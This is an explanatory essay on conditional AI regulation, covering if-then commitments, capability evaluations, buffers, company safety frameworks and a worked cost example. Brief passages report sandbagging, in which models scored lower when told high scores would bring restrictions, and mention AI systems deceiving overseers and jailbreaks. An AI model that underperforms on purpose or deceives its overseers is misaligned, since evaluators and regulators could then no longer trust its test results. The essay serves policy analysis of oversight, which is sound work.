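# Tying AI Rules to Future Evidence: If-Then Commitments, Disclosure Laws and Conditional Regulation

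## Why claims about future AI risk are hard to check

Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies would agree now on what must happen if certain evidence appears later. They would not first have to settle how dangerous future AI systems will be.

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Many researchers warn that later systems could help someone make a biological weapon, run large cyberattacks or escape human control. Others consider such outcomes unlikely or impossible. No experiment available today would settle the disagreement, which is the difficulty the proposals try to address.

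### What makes a risk claim unverifiable

For a policymaker, a claim about risk is unverifiable if no test available at the time of the decision could settle it. The claim may still be true, and there may be evidence for or against it.

The most serious warnings about AI are hard to check, first of all, because they concern systems that do not exist yet. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models of the day could not yet pose catastrophic risks to international security, though fast and unpredictable changes could come in the following years. By 2025 this was less certain for biological weapons. Several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the second International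 AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems were still not capable of causing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. That would take a future system that is able to undermine human oversight, tends to use this ability harmfully, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

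The harm also has no precedent. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Engineering cannot currently fill this gap. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specified harmful behaviour.

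Warnings about catastrophe are also hard to check because the event that would confirm them is the one everyone wants to prevent. A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared this to nuclear winter, where ideally the evidence never arrives. If a safeguard does stop a disaster, a sceptic can still say there was nothing to stop, and nobody can rerun history without the safeguard to check.

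Sceptics who say future systems will be harmless are also making a claim about machines that nobody has built, so their position has the same weakness, though people notice it less. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, because whoever has to make the case loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Four kinds of evidence

In this dispute, policymakers mostly see observed harms, incidents that did no serious damage, tests of what a model can do, and forecasts.

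Observed harm is the most persuasive kind of evidence. Fraudsters have used AI to clone voices, pose as executives or family members and trick victims into transferring money. Such cases show that the harm happens and how, and enough of them would show how often, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these crimes remain limited. But evidence of one type of harm does not establish the risk of another. Cases of voice fraud, for example, are not evidence of whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen.

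An incident without serious harm is closer to a near miss in aviation. Suppose a company discovers that criminals are using its model to prepare a cyberattack and closes their accounts in time. The company now knows that this misuse is possible outside the laboratory, that someone is attempting it, and that one safeguard worked, but not how bad the next attempt will be. Some people read such incidents as a warning, and others as proof that the safeguards work. The incidents also provide evidence only if someone notices and discloses them, which is why Bengio and colleagues count the lack of incident reporting among the obstacles to judging whether current precautions reduce risk.

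A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous or sensitive task. Evaluators can run it before the model is released, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But risk also depends on who has access to the model, what materials they can get, and which safeguards are in place. Evaluators focus on capability partly because they can measure it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

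Of the four, only forecasts address systems that do not exist yet. They are based on extrapolated trends, scenarios or expert judgement, and they are the least well supported.

The more directly evidence bears on a catastrophe, the later it tends to arrive. Forecasts come early but convince few people outside the camp that made them. Observed harm convinces nearly everyone, but for the worst outcomes it comes too late. Most proposals for conditional rules therefore rely on capability evaluations, which fall between the two in both timing and persuasiveness.

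### How a capability evaluation works

Evaluators begin with threat modelling, in which they work out, step by step, how a person (or an AI system acting alone) could cause harm and which of those steps a model might make easier. They then choose an ability to test, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or finding a flaw in real software. They write tasks that require this ability, such as multiple-choice questions, programming problems or work in a simulated office, and decide what will count as success.

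Next they run the model with instructions, tools and computing time, since a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is. They score its attempts against a baseline, often human performance on the same tasks. Many evaluators also use red-teaming, in which experts attack the model and adapt their attacks as they learn how it responds. The developer can then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which it considers additional safety measures necessary.

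One well-known series of tests measures how long a task a model can complete. Researchers assembled 170 software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take a person minutes to features that take days. In 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human professional two and a half hours, and less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. At a required success rate of 80%, the task length fell to between 20 and 30 minutes. The same models could therefore be described as handling half-hour tasks or two-and-a-half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate required. The higher standard makes sense for office software, but a 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

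A pass in such a test is more informative than a fail. In a competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That shows the ability exists, and the only question is what it leads to outside the contest. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators used the wrong prompt or too few tools. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use, a pattern known as sandbagging.

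Even an accurate benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In one study, language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored nearly the same on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

### How far forecasts diverge

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 from an expert panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May.

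Some of that two-decade gap comes from definitions. The panel had to imagine a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The panel's forecast was still wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Hassabis leads a company laboratory competing to build AGI, and he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. As recently as December 2025, he had estimated that AGI was five to ten years away.

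Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on which expert answers it. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey, reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The survey team could not fully explain the difference.

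The same researchers gave a median estimate of 10%, and a mean of about 18%, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, and the survey team cautioned that even expert judgement may be inaccurate in such cases. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied.

People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it means. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a survey because considerable disagreement remained over how to interpret evaluation results. It asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, how much AI might speed up its own development and how that would affect society. Bengio and colleagues report figures from a pilot study on this subject, in which the specialists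 saw a 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, and the superforecasters saw an 8% chance.

Forecasters' track records help a little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he also marked his own predictions as too slow. The institute's panel offers a small example of the pattern. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the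 survey was still open. This is a reason to give the faster forecasts more weight on the pace of capabilities, but scoring past forecasts cannot show whether the resulting systems will do harm.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes. Measures that governments adopt early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and if capabilities advance suddenly, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

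Acting early has drawbacks. Some governance schemes use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need closer attention. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold. Demis Hassabis expressed the general worry in October 2026, when he told an interviewer that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The same article reports that a week earlier he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their safety standards. He may sincerely hold both views, which together illustrate the dilemma between regulating badly and acting too late.

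Waiting reduces lead time, the time between the trigger for a response and the point when the required safeguards or rules are working. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. The problem is worse for loss of control, because the remedy includes technical research that nobody has finished. The 2025 edition of the safety report warns that, if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly deceive their overseers, a government that waits until the risk is clear may not have enough time left for that research.

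How long a society can safely wait for evidence depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities appear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but says AI progress does not usually come in large jumps as long as developers increase computing power and other inputs smoothly. On that view, a developer can safely put off addressing some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. Bengio and colleagues are less sure. Models have sometimes acquired a skill suddenly, as when they became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A rule that waits for evidence adds little risk if the jumps are rare and small, but if they are common, the evidence may not appear until the danger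 does.

### Three designs and two opposed claims

Three approaches are meant to escape the dilemma by deciding on the response before the evidence arrives. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and work is delayed if they are not." Developers can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or a law can require them, as California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have done. A disclosure-first law requires developers to publish and report what they know about their models, and leaves most limits on conduct for later. Conditional regulation consists of binding rules or government powers that apply only once specified evidence exists.

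Supporters claim that such designs let experts avoid the dispute over speculative risk. The writer for Transformer argued that, with if-then commitments, people who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can still discuss what to do if it does. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy gives up little by signing, because they believe the conditions will never be met, while someone who expects a catastrophe gets protections that are ready in time.

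The opposing view is that these designs concede too much to people who want to see harm before acting. It draws on *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. The paper also argues that the tobacco and fossil-fuel debates show how calls for "evidence-based policy" can delay regulation and protect an industry. The worry about conditional rules is that a government that agrees to wait for a trigger has already accepted that the burden of proof lies with those who warn of the risk.

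## What an if-then commitment consists of

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Holden Karnofsky describes an if-then commitment as a requirement for safeguards combined with a duty to delay deploying, or even developing, a model until they are in place. The delay is the main burden on the developer. Without it, the promise would be only a plan, because the developer could release the model on schedule whether or not the safeguards were ready.

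The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines if-then commitments broadly, as any agreement, framework or regulation that specifies actions to take once certain conditions are met. A speed limit that applies only in wet weather would fit this definition. Karnofsky's narrower definition is more useful here because it requires the condition to be something the model can do and the commitment to cover the case in which safeguards are not ready in time.

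### The capability threshold

Karnofsky works through one example at length, a future model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the skills to make such a weapon, and few of them would want to. A model that gave anyone the help of an expert adviser would remove much of the protection this provides.

The capability threshold in the example is the ability to give a malicious person interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He says a "substantial" chance might mean one above 10 percent. These numbers affect which models reach the threshold. With a larger budget, a weaker model's help might be enough,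 and with a required success rate of 50 percent, some quite dangerous models would not reach it. He does not define how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he uses the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

Companies have been less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects their wording. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set its threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI wrote of "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither company gave a budget, a deadline or a probability, so their staff would have to decide what "significantly" or "meaningful" means when they are already assessing a model.

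Not every worrying ability needs a threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, had a plausible route to very large harm, and required difficult safeguards. He wanted either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. If a cheap, quick measure would remove a risk, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger. If-then commitments are for safeguards so expensive or slow to build that developers would otherwise put them off.

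Besides the weapons adviser, his candidates were models that could greatly strengthen a state's weapons programme, make professional persuasion far more cost-effective, strengthen a state's cyber operations, speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, or automate AI research itself. He presented the list as a sketch. He noted that the companies had not explained how they chose their own thresholds.

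### The test that stands in for the threshold

The most direct way to test the weapons threshold would be to recruit determined people with some money and no expertise, ask them all to make and release a weapon, give only half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody should run this experiment, but Karnofsky starts from it as an ideal and works down to tests that are safer, cheaper and less conclusive.

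A less demanding test would have participants carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but involve only harmless materials. These studies are still slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering one group's questions by text message while a control group works without help. This would show which steps novices fail at and where advice makes a difference, though it would not measure any existing model. The researchers could then turn the transcripts into automated questions for real models. They might also find that advice helps less than the theory of the risk assumes.

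The lowest tier of tests consists of questions about chemistry and biology, the most common kind of test when Karnofsky was writing. These questions are much easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work, so a model that answers them worse than a person without AI is unlikely to make a good adviser, provided the testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance. A model that answers them well, however, may still be unable to give that guidance.

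Easy tests can reassure people while models are weak, but they become uninformative as models improve. Karnofsky proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons case, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model could pass and still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the threshold, and put the safeguards in place.

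### The buffer

Tests take time and models can improve between them, so a commitment triggered only by clear proof may take effect too late. Developers can leave a buffer by setting the trigger at a lower level of ability than the one they fear.

Karnofsky quotes the arithmetic in Anthropic's first policy. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so if a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 10. A model at 9.9 units would not trigger them, and training could continue until the next test, at 39.6 units. The model would trigger that test while still about a third below the dangerous level.

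The calculation works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with compute. A sudden jump between two tests could take a model past both the trigger and the real threshold. A buffer will also sometimes lead the company to restrict a model that is not dangerous.

### The safeguards and the duty to delay

If a model has the ability in Karnofsky's example, its developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the model so that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training.

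The first requirement addresses jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its rules. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals on nearly any subject. The second, keeping the model's weights secure, is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, however well it works.

Both requirements describe a result and leave the method open. A red team checks the first by trying to extract the dangerous advice, and certifies the safeguards only if it cannot. For the second, Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a US research organisation, on the security needed against different kinds of thief. Some early policies were vaguer about this part of the commitment than about the threshold. In 2024, Google DeepMind listed dangerous abilities and possible safeguards but decided case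 by case which safeguards to apply to each ability.

The rule especially restricts open models, whose developers publish the weights. Developers can meet neither requirement once the weights are public, so they could not openly release a model over the threshold. Karnofsky did not say whether that would be right, because open models have large benefits and some risks may justify better security but not the loss of those benefits.

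If the developer cannot meet the requirements, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Google DeepMind left itself more flexibility, writing that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

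### Who decides, and when the promise lapses

In the policies that Karnofsky described, the developer ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards. Most of the checks were internal. OpenAI planned to make its reports and decisions visible to its board, and Anthropic promised to share test results with its governing bodies and let staff report breaches anonymously. Both said they intended to use outside auditors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on the dangers of AI, but Karnofsky, who was much more hopeful about these policies, also thought their long-run success depended on outside auditors and regulation.

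An escape clause covers the case in which a company keeps its promise and a less careful competitor overtakes it. METR's draft clause is deliberately uncomfortable to use. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. If it then continues scaling, it must work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself, and tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Under Karnofsky's one-line version, which requires much less, a developer could stop following its commitments once someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model.

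Careful companies may fall behind without such a clause, but including one makes the strength of each promise depend on the least careful serious competitor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the statements in which companies have acknowledged this problem. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that its framework would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

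### From METR to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Karnofsky worked with METR to define such policies and argue for them in public, and he privately encouraged companies to adopt them, so his primer describes an idea he helped design. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It loosely modelled the policy's levels on US biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for laboratories working with more dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024.

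The idea spread internationally at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies, including US, European, South Korean and Emirati companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models were to them. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

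The text states the delay in strong terms. But the thresholds are for risk, which a company can define in more than one way, and each company sets its own. It should set them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", though the text gives no one outside the company a veto.

According to METR, four more companies had joined by December 2025, and twelve developers had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks he could retrieve, and in September 2026 there were still twelve developers.

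Some of these frameworks are if-then commitments only in a loose sense. Of the twelve, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Its lists show only six developers with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These findings are as of December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

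In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that more institutions might publish voluntary commitments over the next year or two, with formal standards and outside audits to follow. Governments could then start writing regulations based on proven practice in perhaps two years. Governments moved at about that speed, but they did not wait for the standards and audits that were supposed to come first. As Zhu notes, California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one.

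### Rules that look similar

A compute threshold also triggers obligations at a fixed point, but it measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10²⁶. A compute threshold is easy to check, and developers know before training whether they will exceed it. A capability threshold requires much more difficult tests but measures something closer to the danger. California's SB 53 uses both. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes its targets as developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power, and the law requires the largest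 of them to define their own capability thresholds.

The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, supports protective measures before harm is scientifically certain. Its stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An if-then commitment usually lets the developer proceed until a test gives a reason to stop, although a buffer makes it somewhat more precautionary. The safeguards that several companies added in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, fall between the two approaches because uncertainty triggered them.

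Legislators sometimes give a law a review clause, which requires that it be re-examined by a certain date, or a sunset clause, under which it expires unless they renew it. Both let later evidence influence the law, but neither settles the response in advance. Anthropic's earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), contained a borderline case. For some abilities that might pose serious risks, including the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, the company declined to specify thresholds or safeguards and promised "ongoing assessments" so that it could set them in a future version. As with an if-then commitment, concern about a capability triggered the promise, but the company promised only a review. Anterola and colleagues found that the February 2026 version dropped the cyberattack category, for which Anthropic had never set a threshold.

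Governments can also prepare without predicting which disaster will come. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrow this approach from defence and disaster planning and contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for the asymptomatic spread of Covid-19.

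In capability-based planning, "capability" refers to what a government can do. Planners collect widely different scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, and ask which powers and skills the state would need in each, such as the ability to shut down a model running on rented computers. The pilot study covered AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, loss of control and concentration of power. The team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and regards the results as illustrative. Twelve of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis. Coordination between institutions and between countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team tried.

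Mengesha and colleagues argue that if-then commitments solve only part of the problem of prediction. The commitments fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when, but somebody still has to name the dangerous capability in advance. Capability-based planning avoids even that, but it has no triggers. It sets out which abilities a government should hold and leaves open when to invest in the more contingent ones. The choice of scenarios can also bring back some of the bias that the method is meant to avoid. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind an older US planning list were about terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own scenarios mostly suit a future of rapid AI progress. They combine the two designs by recommending that a government revisit its plans whenever conditions cross "pre-agreed signposts", which are triggers for another round of planning.

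### The limits Karnofsky stated

Karnofsky thought that if-then commitments suited risks that people can and should prevent in advance. They fit poorly with harms that build up through many smaller incidents, which may be too hard to anticipate and which society may handle better by reacting to them as they occur. For example, Karnofsky expected that early AI-assisted frauds might lead banks to spend more on detection, partly using AI, before the losses became overwhelming.

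The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese contributors with some from Europe and elsewhere, divides risks in a similar way. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for risks whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends quick containment for frequent harms that spread fast, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, such as those on employment and education.

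The Carnegie Endowment primer lists further problems, even for the risks that suit if-then commitments. The science was young, and Karnofsky wanted people to treat the work as "experimenting and prototyping". He cautioned against assuming that the commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He also did not expect a voluntary promise to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long. He wanted governments eventually to regulate developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

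He also accepted that no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. Someone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent is therefore unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance, and they see even a well-designed threshold as guesswork.

The thresholds may be in the wrong places, because the risks that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of yet. Karnofsky's partial answer was that many different threats call for the same safeguards, and that strong security for model weights would probably help against dangers that no threshold covers.

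He had a weaker answer to uneven enforcement. If the rules bind only responsible developers, or only those developers keep their word, irresponsible ones may gain an advantage. His temporary remedy was the escape clause. In 2024 he hoped nobody would need it soon, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues note that by 2026 Anthropic had made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures it could verify.

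## Whether a trigger removes the need to agree on forecasts

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability (X) soon and people who doubt it will ever come. The compromise can work only if five things are true.

1. The two sides disagree about whether X will arrive, but agree on what its arrival would require.
2. They accept the same test for X.
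3. The test gives its answer early enough to act on.
4. The rule costs the doubter little if X never arrives.
5. The rule still holds when X does arrive.

If all five are true, each side can keep its own forecast and sign the same rule. Otherwise, someone has a reason to refuse or to sign without intending to follow it.

### Objections and replies

People who disagree about whether X will arrive often disagree about what would follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages, and two people can agree about one stage and disagree about the next. Someone might accept that a model will soon be able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, yet expect nearly all novices to fail in the laboratory. That person would see no need for expensive safeguards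 when the model arrived. The best reply is to include the consequence in the definition of X. Karnofsky's weapons threshold does this by covering only models whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success. Few people would deny that those models need safeguards. But the more of the consequence a definition includes, the harder it is to test whether a model meets it.

Both sides also have to accept the test before they know the result and keep accepting it afterwards. The worried side can blame the prompts if the model fails, and the doubters can say that it relied on brittle memorisation of similar tasks if it passes, a possibility Karnofsky also raises.

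The usual remedy is to agree on the method, and on who will run the test, before anyone knows which side the result will favour. Scientists with opposing theories sometimes do this in an "adversarial collaboration", where they agree in advance on what data would move each of them towards the other's position. This does not reliably settle the dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports scholars' answers when asked whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Many of the last group said that the work had refined both theories without deciding between them. That is a good outcome for science, but a similar result would not settle whether a rule's trigger had been met.

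A rule triggered by X protects people only if the test detects X early enough to put the safeguards in place before X does damage. Supporters can reply that a buffer provides that time, but doubters will object to the extra false alarms it brings.

According to the primer, someone who thinks X is remote can expect the commitment to require little beyond running evaluations. A doubter could reply that evaluations take time and money, that every false alarm brings the full cost of the safeguards, and that governments may tighten the thresholds once a testing system exists. Whether these burdens are small depends on what would happen without the rule. If the likely alternative is a law that imposes safeguards on every large model, a conditional rule is less burdensome, even with some false alarms. If the likely alternative is no rule at all, the conditional rule only adds to the burden. The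 compromise should therefore appeal most to doubters who expect a stricter law to pass otherwise.

The last premise is that the rule holds once X arrives. Someone who signs because they are sure X will never come has not seriously considered paying for the safeguards. When X does come, the developer who has to pay for them has a strong reason to dispute the test or rewrite the promise, as Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Supporters can reply that an earlier promise shifts the burden of proof. A developer who wants to go ahead must explain why the promise no longer applies, whereas without it critics would have to make the whole case for delay. Lawmakers can make the rule harder to abandon by putting it in a statute or giving an outsider the final decision. Doubters will also think harder before agreeing to a rule they cannot leave.

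### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, safeguards cost 20 units and prevent a loss of 100 units that would otherwise be certain if X happened. Someone who weighs expected costs will want safeguards if they think X is more than 20% likely, because a 20% chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 20, the same as the safeguards cost.

Suppose X would cause a loss of 100, and safeguards that prevent the loss cost 20. A worried party who thinks X is 50% likely expects to lose 50 without safeguards, so they are willing to pay for them. A doubter who thinks X is 1% likely expects to lose 1, so they refuse. The two agree on the cost, the loss and the logic, but only one of them wants safeguards now because their forecasts differ.

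Suppose that a free and perfect test for X exists, and that someone proposes the rule "if X, then safeguards". The worried party expects to pay 20 half the time, an average of 10, which is better than paying 20 for certain. The doubter expects to pay 20 one time in a hundred, an average of 0.2, which is better than an expected loss of 1. Both accept the rule without changing their forecasts. But the doubter gains only 0.8, so they would refuse if their share of the cost of testing were higher than that.

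Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one is run on 1,000 models, catches 90% of those with X, and gives a false alarm on 10% of those without it.

Out of 1,000 cases, the worried party expects 500 to have X. The test catches 450 of these and gives a false alarm for 50 of the other 500. Of the 500 positive results, 450 are true, so after a positive result the worried party is 90% sure of X. After a negative result their estimate falls to 10%, which is low enough for them to go without safeguards.

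The doubter thinks that only 10 of the 1,000 have X. The test catches 9 of these and gives a false alarm for 99 of the other 990. Of the 108 positive results, 9 are true, so the doubter is now about 8% sure of X. That is a large increase from 1%, but still below the 20% at which safeguards are justified, so the doubter still refuses them even after taking the result fully into account.

A better test could change the doubter's mind. They would accept safeguards if at least one in five positive results were true. With 9 true positives, the test could produce at most 36 false positives among the 990 models without X, a rate of about 3.6%.

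The table shows what each side expects to pay on average, counting both the safeguards and any losses.

| Policy | Worried party (X at 50%) | Doubter (X at 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 1 |
| Safeguards now | 20 | 20 |
| Safeguards if a perfect test finds X | 10 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards if the imperfect test finds X | 15 | 2.3 |
| Safeguards if two independent imperfect tests both find X | 17.7 | 0.55 |

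With the imperfect test, the doubter expects to be worse off under the rule than with no safeguards, so they would refuse to sign even before seeing a result. The disagreement over the forecast becomes a disagreement over the test. To sign, the doubter has to believe that false alarms happen less than 3.6% of the time, while the worried party would want safeguards after a positive result however common false alarms were.

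The rate that the doubter cares about is hard to measure, because evaluators would need models that they knew to be harmless. To check how many true cases the test catches, they would also need models that they knew to be dangerous, and none exist if X is an ability that no model has yet shown. Both sides would have to estimate the test's accuracy, and they might well do so in ways that suit their forecasts. This is one way to end up in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where nobody can show that a risk is low or persuade others that it is high.

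A second test could restore the agreement. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a doubter who sees two positive results is 45% sure of X and wants safeguards, so both sides would sign, as the last row of the table shows. But to get the doubter's agreement, the worried party has to accept a rule that misses 19% of true cases instead of 10%, which raises its expected loss from 15 to 17.7. Independence is also hard to achieve. If a model passed the first test because it had memorised similar tasks, it will probably pass a second test built from the same kind of task.

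Cheaper safeguards would also help. If they cost 8 instead of 20, the doubter would accept them after a single positive result.

Even with the imperfect test, at the original cost, the rule suits anyone who initially thinks X is between about 3% and 69% likely, because they would want safeguards after a positive result but not after a negative one. Without a test, people in that range would disagree, with those above 20% wanting safeguards and those below 20% not. A trigger therefore lets people with a wider range of forecasts support the same rule, and a better test widens that range further. With this test, the rule still does not suit someone who thinks X is 1% or 90% likely.

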